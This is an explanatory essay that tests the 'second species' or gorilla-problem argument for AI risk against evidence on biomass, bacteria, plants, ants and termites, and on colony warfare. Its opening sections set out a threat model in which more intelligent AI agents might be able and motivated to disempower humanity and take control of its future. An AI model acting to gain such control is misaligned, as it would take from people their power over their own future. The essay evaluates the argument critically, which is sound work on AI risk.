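# Does Ecological Dominance Across Species Track Intelligence?

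## What is the argument from human dominance?

The second species argument is an argument in AI safety for expecting danger from advanced artificial intelligence. Humans control what happens to gorillas, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. If that explanation is right, an AI more intelligent than humans might come to control what happens to humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. The argument combines a claim about machines with a claim about biology, and the biological claim can be tested using evidence about animals, plants and human history without any view about computers.

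### The premises

The most explicit statement is AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page whose primary author is Katja Grace. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. In paraphrase, the argument runs:

1. Humans dominate the other animals, to the point of driving some of them extinct, mainly because of superior cognitive abilities.
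   - When humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it.
   - The reason is that humans are more cognitively capable.
2. So if another "species" appears with abilities above the human level, humans will lose control of what happens next, and most of the future's value will go with it.
3. AI will be that species.

The "so" in line 2 marks a large inference. Line 1 explains only the human case, while line 2 extends the explanation to any being that outthinks humans and adds that the outcome would be bad. That last claim depends on what the new being wants, so no fact about gorillas could settle it.

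Russell gives two shorter versions of the argument. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) presents it from the gorillas' perspective. Around ten million years ago, their ancestors accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond the one humans allow them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines substantially more intelligent than they are. In a later essay, *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues more briefly that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, that humans will build machines with more of it, and that they therefore face the problem of permanently keeping power over things more powerful than themselves.

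The name "second species" comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) includes a mechanism that the other short versions leave out. Intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, which give them control over the world. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people can.) Ngo concedes that the short version rests on vague concepts and intuitions, and replaces it with four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; those goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will end up in control of humanity's future. None of these claims is about animals, and the comparison with other species now serves as a reason to believe the last one.

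The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is the most cautious of the three, calling the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees. Human control over other species also has limits, and intelligence may not be the best explanation of the control humans do have. Carlsmith gives most weight to the point that humans can shape much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

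Three years later, in the essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith reduced the argument to a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary". Carlsmith likes this version as an intuition pump but again denies that it is airtight. Because the premise already assumes that the AIs have more power, the argument does not depend on how humans gained their power.

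*Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides the worry about superintelligent AI agents into two claims, that they might be able to disempower humanity and that they might be motivated to do it. Human dominance over animals bears mainly on the first claim, and is only one way to argue for it. The second species argument is one of eleven in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, and most of the others make no comparison between species, so they do not depend on it.

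AI Impacts records three standard objections to the argument. First, intelligence does not seem to go with dominance among animals in general, since elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense. Second, "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term, since a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but does not dominate anyone. Third, human success may be collective, resulting from people communicating and storing knowledge rather than from what any single brain can do.

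### Measuring dominance

The objection about moths shows how much depends on the word "dominate". Ecological dominance means holding an outsized share of living matter, numbers, range or energy, or having an outsized effect on other species. In practice that comes to five measures:

- Biomass is the total mass of a group of organisms. Some researchers give it as live weight and others as dry carbon, and mixing the two ruins a comparison, because an animal weighing 100 kilograms contains only about 15 kilograms of carbon.
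- Numbers are a count of individuals, which favours small organisms.
- Range is the area, or the variety of habitats, in which a group lives.
- Share of energy is the portion of the energy captured by plants that a group eats, burns or diverts to its own use.
- Control over other species is the power to decide whether another species survives and how it lives.

A group can score high on one of these and near zero on another. Control is also narrower than effect. A fungus that wipes out a species of frog has an enormous effect on the frogs but no control over their fate, because it could not have chosen to spare them.

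The second species argument is about control. According to Russell, gorillas are in trouble because their future depends on human choices, and human body mass is irrelevant. Critics sometimes change the measure without noticing. In its list of arguments, AI Impacts offers insects as the counterexample because they are found everywhere and are not very intelligent. This would count against the claim that intelligence makes a group widespread, but not against the claim about control. Comparing elephants with moths gives a better objection, because elephants are more intelligent than moths but do not control them.

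Another question is what to count as one competitor. Humans are a single species, while ants are a clade (an ancestor and all its descendants) containing many thousands of species. Comparing the total weight of all ants with that of all humans can be informative, but it sets an entire clade against a single species.

### Measuring intelligence

Intelligence here means flexible problem-solving, an individual's ability to deal with a problem that neither instinct nor practice has prepared it for. A well-ventilated termite mound is not evidence of intelligence in this sense if its builders follow inherited rules. A crow that bends an unfamiliar piece of wire into a hook to reach food is better evidence. This definition is close to one that Ngo takes from the AI researcher Shane Legg, the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks.

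Russell defines intelligence differently. In *Human Compatible*, Russell counts humans and machines as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. In the later essay, Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. Together, these make the claim that intelligence brings power close to true by definition, so no study of animals could test it. Carlsmith avoids this problem by declining to equate intelligence with achieving objectives, and instead uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. A creature could have plenty of those abilities and still be powerless, so the claim is worth testing in this sense of intelligence.

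In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), the essayist Mike Brock complains that people who use the gorilla comparison start describing what vastly greater intelligence would do before they have said what intelligence is. He says the comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without establishing which capacities would put humans in that position. The complaint is fair to the short versions of the argument. It has less force against Ngo's version, because Ngo identifies the capacities as coordination and technology, but leaves open how far individual intelligence explains them.

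Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that people pass on by social learning and improve over generations, beyond what one individual could invent. Most people can learn to calculate with Arabic numerals, for example, but very few would have invented them alone. In *Humans evolved through culture more than biology*, the biologist Jonathan Loh argues that the human rise was mostly due to culture, and that intelligence was more a side effect of it than its cause. This view is hard to separate from the argument for intelligence using Carlsmith's cluster of abilities, because the cluster includes learning and communicating, which are also how culture is passed on. Defining "intelligence" as what an individual can work out, and "culture" as what it receives from others, makes it possible to ask which mattered more.

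Nobody can give a gorilla, a crow and a carp the same intelligence test, so biologists who compare hundreds of species usually fall back on brains. Raw size is no use, since big animals tend to have big brains whatever their abilities. Relative brain size compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for its body weight. In a well-known formula from the psychologist Harry Jerison, the expected brain of a mammal, in grams, is

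0.12 × (body weight in grams)^(2/3)

A 64-kilogram person weighs 64,000 grams. The cube root of 64,000 is 40, the square of 40 is 1,600, and 0.12 × 1,600 gives an expected brain weight of 192 grams. A typical human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, which is about seven times the average for a mammal of the same body weight.

If the same person gains fat and reaches 125 kilograms, the expected brain weight rises to 300 grams and the ratio drops to 4.5, though the person's mind hasn't changed. The ratio can also mislead because brains of equal weight can hold very different numbers of neurons, and because a large part of a brain may serve smell or hearing and have little to do with solving problems. The result also depends on which animals are used to set the expected value, and it can't be calculated for plants or microbes.

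Relative brain size is an imperfect measure of intelligence, and random error in a measure tends to make any real relationship look weaker. A study that finds no link between relative brain size and dominance is therefore weaker evidence against a link between intelligence and dominance than it seems. If a study does find a link, intelligence may not be the cause, because large-brained animals often live long and breed slowly, and one of those traits may explain the link instead.

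Related species also can't be treated as independent evidence. Imagine a study of twenty parrot species and twenty pigeon species in which every parrot has a large brain for its body size and a wide range, and every pigeon has a small brain for its body size and a narrow range. The study provides only about one piece of evidence that bigger brains go with wider ranges, because the parrots may all have inherited their brains from one ancestor, and their wide ranges from the same ancestor for some unrelated reason, such as strong wings. An ordinary regression, which fits a straight line through the points, would treat the species as forty separate pieces of evidence.

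Phylogenetic regression is the standard remedy. It fits the same kind of line:

range = a + b × relative brain size + error

Ordinary and phylogenetic regression differ in how they treat the error term, the part of each species' range that the line leaves unexplained. Ordinary regression assumes that these errors are independent. Phylogenetic regression assumes that two species have more similar errors the more ancestry they share, so the single contrast between parrots and pigeons has little effect on the slope, b. The slope depends mainly on whether lineages in many separate parts of the family tree spread more widely when their brains grew. Even then, b describes an association and cannot show that the brains caused the spread.

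### What "tracks" could mean

The claim that dominance tracks intelligence could mean that ranking all species by intelligence would give roughly the same order as ranking them by dominance. Comparisons between elephants and moths, or chimpanzees and mice, count against this version of the claim. Testing it would require something like a census of living things, most of which have no brain and would score zero for intelligence.

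A more modest claim is that intelligence gives an advantage among animals that are otherwise alike. Of two songbirds with similar bodies and diets, the better problem-solver might be more likely to survive in a new country. Phylogenetic regression is well suited to testing this claim. The claim could be true even if there is no pattern across life as a whole, because intelligence may help a songbird compete with other songbirds without bringing songbirds any closer to bacteria in number.

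AI Impacts' first premise concerns only humans and says that their intelligence caused their dominance. Comparisons among other animals can make this more or less plausible, but they cannot settle it, because humans are one species with one history. The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a sample of one, and that chimpanzees, though intelligent, live alongside leopards and sometimes die in encounters with them. The post suggests, as a guess, that a qualitative divide separates humans from every other animal, and that being on the right side of it matters far more than being somewhat smarter. If so, intelligence could fail to track dominance everywhere else in nature and still explain the human case. The post leaves open whether a second divide of that kind lies between humans and AI.

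"Caused" is also ambiguous. Intelligence may have been necessary for human dominance, since apes with the minds of chimpanzees would never have built farms or guns, but that does not make it sufficient. Human intelligence may not have led to dominance without hands, language, large groups and a long accumulation of culture. AI Impacts' first premise, that dominance is "primarily" due to cognitive ability, could still be true if many of these were also needed. The second premise, that a more intelligent newcomer will take control, holds only if intelligence is close to sufficient or the newcomer also has whatever else humans needed. A pattern across many species would have supported this prediction directly. Without one, the prediction rests on a single case and on explaining that case correctly.

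## Which organisms dominate the Earth?

Plants dominate the Earth by weight. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass of every major group of organisms, which totals about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold about 80% of that. All animals together, including every species with a brain, hold less than half of one per cent.

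Later studies supply better figures for some of the animals. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, estimated the ants. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, covered the land arthropods, meaning insects, spiders, mites and other animals with jointed legs and an outer skeleton. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025), in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, followed the mammals over time. With everything in carbon, the ranking is:

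| Group | Biomass (million tonnes of carbon) | Compared with humans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450,000 | 7,500 times | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Bacteria | 70,000 | 1,200 times | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Fungi | 12,000 | 200 times | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Arthropods, including ants | about 1,200 | 20 times | Bar-On and colleagues (sea), Rosenberg and colleagues (land) |
| Livestock | 100 | 1.7 times | Bar-On and colleagues |
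| Humans | 60 | 1 | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Ants | 12 | one fifth | Schultheiss and colleagues |
| Wild mammals | 7 to 9 | about one eighth | Bar-On and colleagues, Greenspoon and colleagues |

Most living matter belongs to either very small or very large organisms, for reasons unrelated to intelligence. According to *The sizes of life*, biomass peaks among bacteria and similar microbes, which weigh about a thousandth of a trillionth of a gram each, and again among organisms of around ten tonnes, the weight of a big tree.

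Rosenberg and colleagues put the dry weight of land arthropods at 300 million tonnes, which corresponds to about 1,000 million tonnes of live weight and 150 million tonnes of carbon. Living humans weigh about 430 million tonnes and contain roughly 60 million tonnes of carbon. Measured in carbon, land arthropods therefore outweigh humans by more than two to one. Comparing the live weight of humans with the carbon in arthropods would wrongly suggest that humans outweigh arthropods by almost three to one.

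### How biologists estimate global biomass

Biologists usually estimate a group's total by sampling a habitat, working out how much of the group lives in each square metre, and multiplying by the area of similar habitat. The ant estimate shows that the total can depend heavily on how they calculate it from the samples.

Schultheiss and colleagues took counts from studies in which researchers had collected every ant in a measured patch of fallen leaves. They averaged the counts for each biome (a broad type of region, such as tropical savanna), multiplied each average by the biome's area, and got a total of about 3 quadrillion ants on the ground. To this they added a rough figure for ants in trees, from studies in which researchers fogged the branches with insecticide and collected what fell. Both methods catch mainly foragers, which make up only about 22% of a colony, so the team multiplied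 the sum by 100/22 and got almost 20 quadrillion ants. At 0.62 milligrams of carbon per ant, they contain 12.3 million tonnes of carbon.

The last correction alone raises the answer four and a half times. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) suggests that the total is probably too low, since it leaves out ants that live underground and relies on fogging from the forest floor, which misses many ants higher up. In one Bornean forest, fogging every layer of the canopy collected 806 ants per square metre, compared with 40 for fogging from the ground. The paper also points out that earlier estimates relied on even less evidence. The first, published in 1983, appeared in a children's book that gave no calculation. The popular claim that ants weigh as much as people comes from some of these older estimates, and the newer data don't support it.

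Plants are much easier to measure than bacteria, because countries keep forest inventories and satellites can record the height and number of trees. Bar-On and colleagues took their plant figure from another team's seven biomass maps, which combine both kinds of evidence, and they consider it accurate to within a factor of 1.2. For bacteria they give a factor of 10, so the true mass could be anywhere from 7 to 700 billion tonnes of carbon. About 90% of bacterial mass lies deep under the sea floor or in underground water, where few people have taken samples. When researchers drilled at a wider variety of sites, the estimate for microbes beneath the sea floor fell about a hundredfold. Bar-On and colleagues therefore put the chance that plants outweigh bacteria at about 90%.

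Human biomass is the easiest to estimate because the population is known and the average body weight is around 50 kilograms, children included. Wild mammal biomass is harder to estimate. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) explains that global population reports exist for only about 6% of land mammal species, though those species account for most of the weight. Researchers use a statistical model to estimate the rest. The resulting error could shift the wild share of mammal biomass, currently 5%, by a few percentage points, but couldn't bring it close to half.

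### Mammals since 1850

Humans do dominate by weight among mammals. According to Greenspoon and colleagues, wild mammals had a total live weight of about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domestic mammals together. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (Weizmann Institute of Science, 2025) reports that humans and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million. Whales account for much of the loss, since industrial hunting cut marine mammals from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million.

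The older figures rest on limited records and become less certain further back in time. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* (Manzano, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) compares two published estimates of the total mass of plant-eating mammals near the end of the last ice age, 200 million and 800 million tonnes. The lower estimate implies that humans and their livestock have multiplied the mass of large plant-eaters several times over, while the higher implies that livestock have mostly replaced wild animals. Under either estimate, wild mammals have lost most of their total mass.

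Human travel has grown even faster than humanity's total weight. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the total weight of each group of animals by the distance its members travel in a year. The result is about 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres for humans and about 100 billion for all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods together. Marine animals still exceed humans, at about 30,000 billion, but their total has fallen from 80,000 billion in 1850, mostly because of fishing and whaling.

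The comparison favours humans because it includes travel in vehicles, which accounts for about 80% of human movement. Human walking alone comes to 600 billion tonne-kilometres, six times the best estimate for wild land animals. But the team's upper estimate for those animals is about 700 billion, so the human lead on foot is likely rather than certain.

### How organisms without brains succeed

Plants use sunlight to make sugar from carbon dioxide and water, while animals and fungi have to get their energy from other organisms, living or dead. Animals that eat plants burn most of the energy they get to stay alive, so there is far more plant than animal biomass on land. Plants also build up mass in wood, which decays slowly and holds their leaves above those of their competitors. *The Woody Planet* estimates that the world has about 3 trillion trees, and that their stems and trunks make up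 about 60% of all biomass.

Even if we exclude stems and trunks because wood is mostly dead tissue, plants have about 150 billion tonnes of carbon in their roots and leaves. Fungi have 12 billion, and bacteria outside the deep underground have 9 billion.

The pattern reverses in the sea, where Bar-On and colleagues find about 1 billion tonnes of carbon in organisms that photosynthesise and 5 billion in those that feed on others. The producers can support a greater mass of consumers because they are mostly microscopic and replace themselves within days, while a fish may live for years.

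Bacteria have a wider range of chemistry than plants. Some live on hydrogen or sulphur compounds from rocks and need no light, so they can live far underground. Others turn nitrogen from the air into a form that living things can use. Humans learned to do this on an industrial scale only in the early twentieth century, using high pressure and temperatures of several hundred degrees, whereas bacteria do it in ordinary soil. Bacteria gained this ability without reasoning, through natural selection, which kept the variants that happened to work over billions of years and a vast number of cells.

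Many bacteria also divide very fast. A cell of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can divide every 20 minutes in warm broth. Each cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and the world's people weigh about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ grams, so it would take about 4.3 × 10²⁶ cells to match them. After 89 divisions, or just under 30 hours, one cell would have become 2⁸⁹ cells, about 6.2 × 10²⁶, which together would outweigh humanity.

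This never happens, because the food runs out. A litre of rich broth can feed roughly 10¹² cells, about a gram of bacteria. If a single cell and its descendants kept dividing every 20 minutes, they would reach that number after 40 divisions, in 13 hours and 20 minutes. A second litre would allow only one more division, which takes another 20 minutes. Ecologists call the population that an environment can support with a given way of life its carrying capacity. Fast division lets bacteria reach this limit sooner but doesn't raise it.

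Fast reproduction can't be the main reason that bacteria weigh so much in total, either. Most of their mass lies deep underground, where populations take from several months to thousands of years to replace themselves. Bacteria there have an enormous habitat and can survive on very little.

When conditions turn bad, some bacteria can also form spores, which are tough, almost inactive cells that can survive drought or even boiling and start growing again years later. Plant seeds do something similar. A spore barely needs food, so it doesn't have to store food and find it again, as a squirrel does to get through the winter.

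Wind and water then carry spores and seeds to new places. They land more or less at random, and most of them die, but a species can survive these losses if it produces enough. A giant puffball fungus can release trillions of spores. If one in a trillion grows into a new puffball, the species continues even though the fungus cannot choose where its spores land.

### How bacteria changed the atmosphere

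Photosynthesis was also behind the largest known change that living things have made to the planet without thought. It began with cyanobacteria, which photosynthesise much as plants do. They use sunlight to split water, build sugar with the hydrogen and release the oxygen as waste:

carbon dioxide + water + light → sugar + oxygen

Decay reverses this reaction. When a cyanobacterium dies and other microbes consume it, they use up about as much oxygen as it released while growing. Oxygen can build up only if some of the dead matter is buried before anything consumes it. For a long time, iron dissolved in the sea and gases from volcanoes removed even this surplus by reacting with it. Around 2.4 billion years ago, production overtook these losses, and oxygen began to accumulate in an atmosphere that had contained almost none. Oxygen levels rose further much later, and it now makes up 21% of the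 air.

Oxygen is poisonous to organisms that have no chemical defences against it. Weyler's popular essay *Biodiversity census* says that many species perished. That is plausible, but microbes leave so few fossils that nobody can count the losses. Some microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen survive today in places such as deep mud and animal guts. Other organisms benefited enormously, because cells that use oxygen get many times more energy from the same food. Large, active animals depend on that energy. Oxygen high in the atmosphere also forms ozone, which shields the land from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

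Humans have changed the atmosphere too, raising carbon dioxide from about 0.028% of the air to more than 0.042% since industrialization began. This increase is extremely fast by geological standards and serious for the climate, but it is much smaller than the rise in oxygen, which went from almost nothing to a fifth of the air. Plants still depend on the same bacterial chemistry, because the parts of their cells that carry out photosynthesis descend from cyanobacteria that came to live inside a larger cell.

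If dominance means having the largest effect on other species, cyanobacteria are arguably more dominant than humans. But like the fungus that kills frogs, they had no control over the species they harmed.

### One species or many thousands

Ants weigh about a fifth as much as humans, which sounds like a fairly close contest. But "ants" covers more than 15,700 named species and subspecies, and humans are one species. Dividing the total gives the average:

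12,300,000 tonnes of carbon ÷ 15,700 ≈ 780 tonnes per kind of ant

Humans contain about 60,000,000 tonnes of carbon, about 77,000 times as much as the average ant species, which contains about 780 tonnes. Schultheiss and colleagues say there may be as many undescribed ant species as described ones, which would roughly double that ratio. A few common ant species surely contain far more carbon than the average, and many rare ones far less, but no single species can come near the human total, because all ants together fall well short of it.

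If the question is whether the ant way of life has been successful, the fair comparison is with another clade, such as mammals. All mammals contain about 170 million tonnes of carbon, some fourteen times as much as ants, but most of that is in humans and the animals they raise. Wild mammals, with thousands of species, weigh slightly less than ants.

When single species are compared by total mass, humans rank near the top but not clearly first. Antarctic krill, a small shrimp-like animal, contains about 50 million tonnes of carbon, which is too close to the human figure to be sure which is larger. Scientific American gives 420 million tonnes of live weight for domestic cattle and 390 million for humans. Using the slightly higher average human body weight from the 2025 movement study puts humans just ahead of cattle. Either way, the mammals closest to humans in total mass are animals that humans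 breed.

Some tree species almost certainly outweigh humanity as well. *The Woody Planet* estimates that stems and trunks hold about 315 billion tonnes of carbon. A species with about one five-thousandth of that would match all the people alive, and a common tree of the northern forests should easily exceed it. So although humans are extraordinarily abundant for a large animal, there is no good reason to call them the most abundant species on Earth.

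### Why the argument needs control

Other measures change the ranking again. Microbes are by far the most numerous organisms. Even soil arthropods number about 10¹⁹, or more than a billion for every person, and over 95% of them are mites and springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects). Our World in Data reports that rodents and bats make up over 90% of individual mammals, though they hold a much smaller share of total mammal weight. Plants capture the most energy from sunlight on land, and microscopic organisms capture the most in the sea. If range includes depth, bacteria extend beyond animals, living in rock and sediment far below where any animal could.

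Humans rank higher on measures of recent effect. Bar-On and colleagues report that total plant biomass has fallen by about half since before civilisation, a loss thousands of times the weight of humanity. Buildings, roads and other human-made objects now outweigh all living things, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science. Humans had a large effect even when their population was small. Our World in Data estimates that fewer than 5 million people were alive when hunting contributed to the loss of many of the world's largest mammals.

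Humans clearly rank first only when dominance is measured by control over other species. One way to recognise control is to ask whether a species' fate would change if another species wanted something different. Industrial whalers removed most of the world's whale mass, and when governments turned against commercial whaling, hunting fell sharply and some whale populations began to recover. Cattle depend on human wishes even more directly, since farmers decide how many are born. This test can't be applied to the influence of cyanobacteria on other species, because cyanobacteria don't want anything.

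A large part of life on Earth remains outside human control. People have cleared rats from many islands, but rats still thrive in cities, and bacteria keep evolving resistance to drugs. The microbes deep below the sea floor are almost entirely beyond human reach. Humans still rank first because no other species has comparable power over so many others.

A sceptic could object that this measure was chosen to flatter humans, since plants rank first by weight, microbes by number, and humans on the one measure that requires an ability to make decisions. A more serious objection is that the definition seems to assume the conclusion. If only a creature with a mind can have control, the dominant species must be intelligent by definition, so its intelligence is not evidence that intelligence leads to dominance.

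The first half of the objection has a good answer, since the second species argument is about control. Cattle collectively outweigh humans but are still under human control, so gorillas would be no safer if they outweighed humans too. An AI wouldn't have to outnumber or outweigh people to be dangerous in this sense, so the success of bacteria and trees is no reason for reassurance.

The second half is partly right. Defining dominance as control rules out bacteria and plants in advance, so their lack of control can't count as evidence that intelligence matters. But the definition doesn't settle the comparison among animals that can make choices. Elephants and chimpanzees choose where to go, what to eat and whom to help, yet neither decides whether any other species survives. Under this definition, then, the ability to make decisions is necessary for control but not sufficient.

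## How did ants and termites succeed?

Ants are a popular counterexample to the idea that intelligence brings dominance. A worker's brain weighs roughly a tenth of a milligram, yet ants live on every continent except Antarctica, and together they weigh about a fifth as much as humanity. One reply is that we should measure the intelligence of the whole colony, which may be able to solve problems that no single ant could.

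### How a colony works

Ants and termites are eusocial: they live in colonies where most members do not breed but work for the few that do. In an ant colony, one or more queens lay the eggs and their daughters do nearly all the work. A worker can pass on her genes without breeding, because the queen's other offspring carry many of the same genes. If she dies defending the nest, more copies of her genes may survive than if she had run away. Likewise, natural selection favours cleverness in workers only if it helps the colony produce more queens and males.

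Workers divide the labour, partly by age and partly by size. *Social Brain Energetics* (Coto and Traniello, 2022) describes how the smallest workers of one leafcutter ant species look after the young and the fungus garden, while medium-sized workers harvest leaves. In species with very large workers, these usually defend the colony or process food. No ant assigns the tasks, and a worker tends to start one when signs that it needs doing, such as the smell of hungry larvae, become strong enough. Once enough workers have responded, the signs fade and the rest stay free for other tasks.

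Chemical trails let a colony exploit food that only one ant has found. *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) reports that when a longhorn crazy ant finds something too heavy to carry, she lays a scent trail that brings others from the nest. In many species, each ant that finds food at the end of a trail adds more scent on the way home, and the scent evaporates if no ant renews it. This can lead a colony to use the shorter of two routes without any ant comparing them. If a round trip takes one minute on the short route and two on the long one, ants on the short route renew their trail twice as often. Newcomers follow the stronger scent and strengthen it further, until nearly all the traffic takes the short route. However, if a still shorter route opens later, the old trail may already be so strong that the colony ignores the new route.

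Some ants choose a new nest in a similar way. A scout that finds a good cavity starts recruiting nestmates sooner than one that finds a poor cavity, so numbers build up faster at the better site. Once a scout meets enough other ants there, she stops leading nestmates to the site and starts carrying the rest of the colony over. *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants* reports that weaver ants also agree without a leader on where to drag a load. In longhorn crazy ants, however, an ant that has just joined the carriers knows where the nest is and briefly steers the group.

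Leafcutter ants cannot digest the tough parts of leaves, so they use the leaves to grow a fungus. Foragers carry the pieces home, and smaller workers chew them to pulp and plant tufts of fungus on top. The fungus breaks down the pulp and grows swollen tips, which the ants eat. Workers weed out foreign moulds, and a young queen leaving to start a colony takes a pellet of the fungus with her. This resembles human farming, but workers inherit the routine and don't have to learn it from other ants. Natural selection has refined it since ants began growing fungus tens of millions of years ago.

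Termites evolved a similar way of life separately. They are social cockroaches, and a colony has a king as well as a queen, with workers of both sexes. Their main advantage is that they can live on wood and dead grass, which few animals can digest. Microbes in their guts break down the plant fibre, and young termites get these microbes from the droppings of their nestmates. Some African and Asian termites also farm a fungus, growing it on their own half-digested plant matter. Workers build mounds, some several metres high, by dropping pellets of moist soil where others have already dropped theirs. Air moves through the finished mound, though no termite planned it. Termite tunnels let rain soak into hard ground, and the clay and nutrients they collect make mounds richer than the surrounding soil, so trees and grass often grow better there.

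### Cheap workers and large colonies

Ant colonies range from tens of workers to millions, according to the University of Maryland's *Ant Societies Rose by Trading Individual Protection for Collective Power*. The difference depends partly on the nutrients needed to make each worker. An ant's cuticle, its outer skeleton, protects it from bites, infection and drying out, but uses up nitrogen and scarce minerals. A colony that puts fewer nutrients into each worker's cuticle can raise more workers from the same food.

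Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*, using x-ray scans of 880 specimens from 507 species. Most were ant workers, with some queens and males, and nine wasps for comparison. A computer program measured the volume of the cuticle and of the whole body in each scan. Cuticle made up 6.6% to 35% of workers' body volume. Larger ants have more cuticle, so the team compared each species' cuticle volume with the volume expected for its body size, much as researchers do when they calculate relative brain size.

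In a phylogenetic regression on 325 species, ant species with larger colonies had lighter armour. Colony size accounted for 44% of the model's explanatory power and diet for another 37%. Predators and fungus eaters, whose food contains more nitrogen, had heavier armour than ants with a mixed diet. Workers in larger colonies were if anything slightly bigger, so the saving came from lighter armour rather than smaller bodies.

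The regression cannot show whether light armour or large colonies came first, so Matte and colleagues compared several causal models on 172 species. Models in which light armour leads to large colonies fitted slightly better than the reverse. Both directions are plausible, since a colony can grow larger when each worker takes fewer resources to produce, and a large colony can more easily protect and replace each worker.

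Lineages with light armour also split into new species faster. The link was statistically significant under four of the team's six methods for estimating the rate of splitting, and narrowly missed significance under the other two. Colony size was not linked to this rate, even in a larger sample of 1,616 species, and neither was body size. The colony figures are mostly counts of workers in one nest, so they understate the size of colonies that occupy several, and the analysis could have missed a weak link. Still, the result is evidence against the simple explanation that ants became so varied because their colonies grew large. The team suggests that ants with light armour could also live in places where food contains little nitrogen.

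A high rate of splitting into new species also doesn't show that a clade is dominant, because a clade can have thousands of species and still be scarce. Matte and colleagues did not measure how abundant their species are or how much they affect other species.

### When numbers beat strength

Large colonies of cheap workers also have an advantage in battle, at least in theory. The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the theory during the First World War, with human armies in mind. Suppose *m* fighters of quality *a* meet *n* fighters of quality *b*, where quality is the rate at which one fighter kills enemies. If everyone can attack at once, then at each moment:

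losses of the first group = b × n

losses of the second group = a × m

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that a × m² − b × n² stays the same throughout the fight. The group with the larger value of quality × number² therefore wins. This is Lanchester's square law, and under it 20 fighters of quality 1 exactly match 10 fighters of quality 4:

1 × 20² = 400 = 4 × 10²

Suppose a fighter of quality 1 kills 0.01 enemies a minute. The twenty weak fighters together kill 0.2 a minute, which is 2% of the ten strong ones. The ten strong fighters, each killing four times as fast, kill 0.4, which is 2% of the twenty weak ones. Both sides shrink by the same percentage, so neither gains on the other. Numbers count twice because a larger group makes more attacks and loses a smaller share of its members with each death.

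In a narrow tunnel, the extra fighters have to wait their turn. Lanchester's linear law then applies, and strength is quality × number. The twenty weaker fighters have a strength of 20 and the ten stronger ones have a strength of 40, so the ten win.

Some ants gang up on their enemies. Scientific American's *Battles among Ants Resemble Human Warfare* describes three small marauder ants holding an enemy still while a larger one cuts it apart. But Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, doubt that the square law suits animals. Lanchester assumed fighters with guns, which kill enemies but don't protect the shooter. Ants fight by grappling, so an ant that is good at killing is probably also good at staying alive, and a tenth attacker on the same victim adds little. In one of their alternative models, strength is quality² × number,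 so the ten strong fighters score 160 and the twenty weak ones still score 20. Data from human wars don't generally support the square law either.

Numbers still played a large role in staged fights. In *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014) put a native European ant in a dish with an invasive relative that is slightly smaller and weaker in duels. When each side had ten ants, an average of 7.6 natives and 3.6 invaders were alive after five hours. When five natives faced fifteen invaders, 1.4 natives and 12.6 invaders survived. Two or three invaders often attacked one native, but the team never saw two natives attack one invader. Results for the ratios in between were erratic, perhaps because each average came from only five fights. An average of 3.4 invaders survived when they started with thirteen, but 10.6 survived when they started with fourteen.

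Terrain also affects how ants fare in battle. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) pitted 20 Australian meat ants against up to 200 Argentine ants, a much smaller invasive species. A meat ant always wins a one-on-one fight, according to their popular account, *Ant warfare*. Fewer meat ants died in containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor, where the small ants could not surround them so easily, than in bare ones. This may help explain why invasive ants do particularly well on disturbed ground, which people have often cleared of undergrowth and fallen wood.

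None of this requires intelligence. A colony can win on open ground by having more workers, and it has more partly because each one takes few resources to produce.

### Can a colony think?

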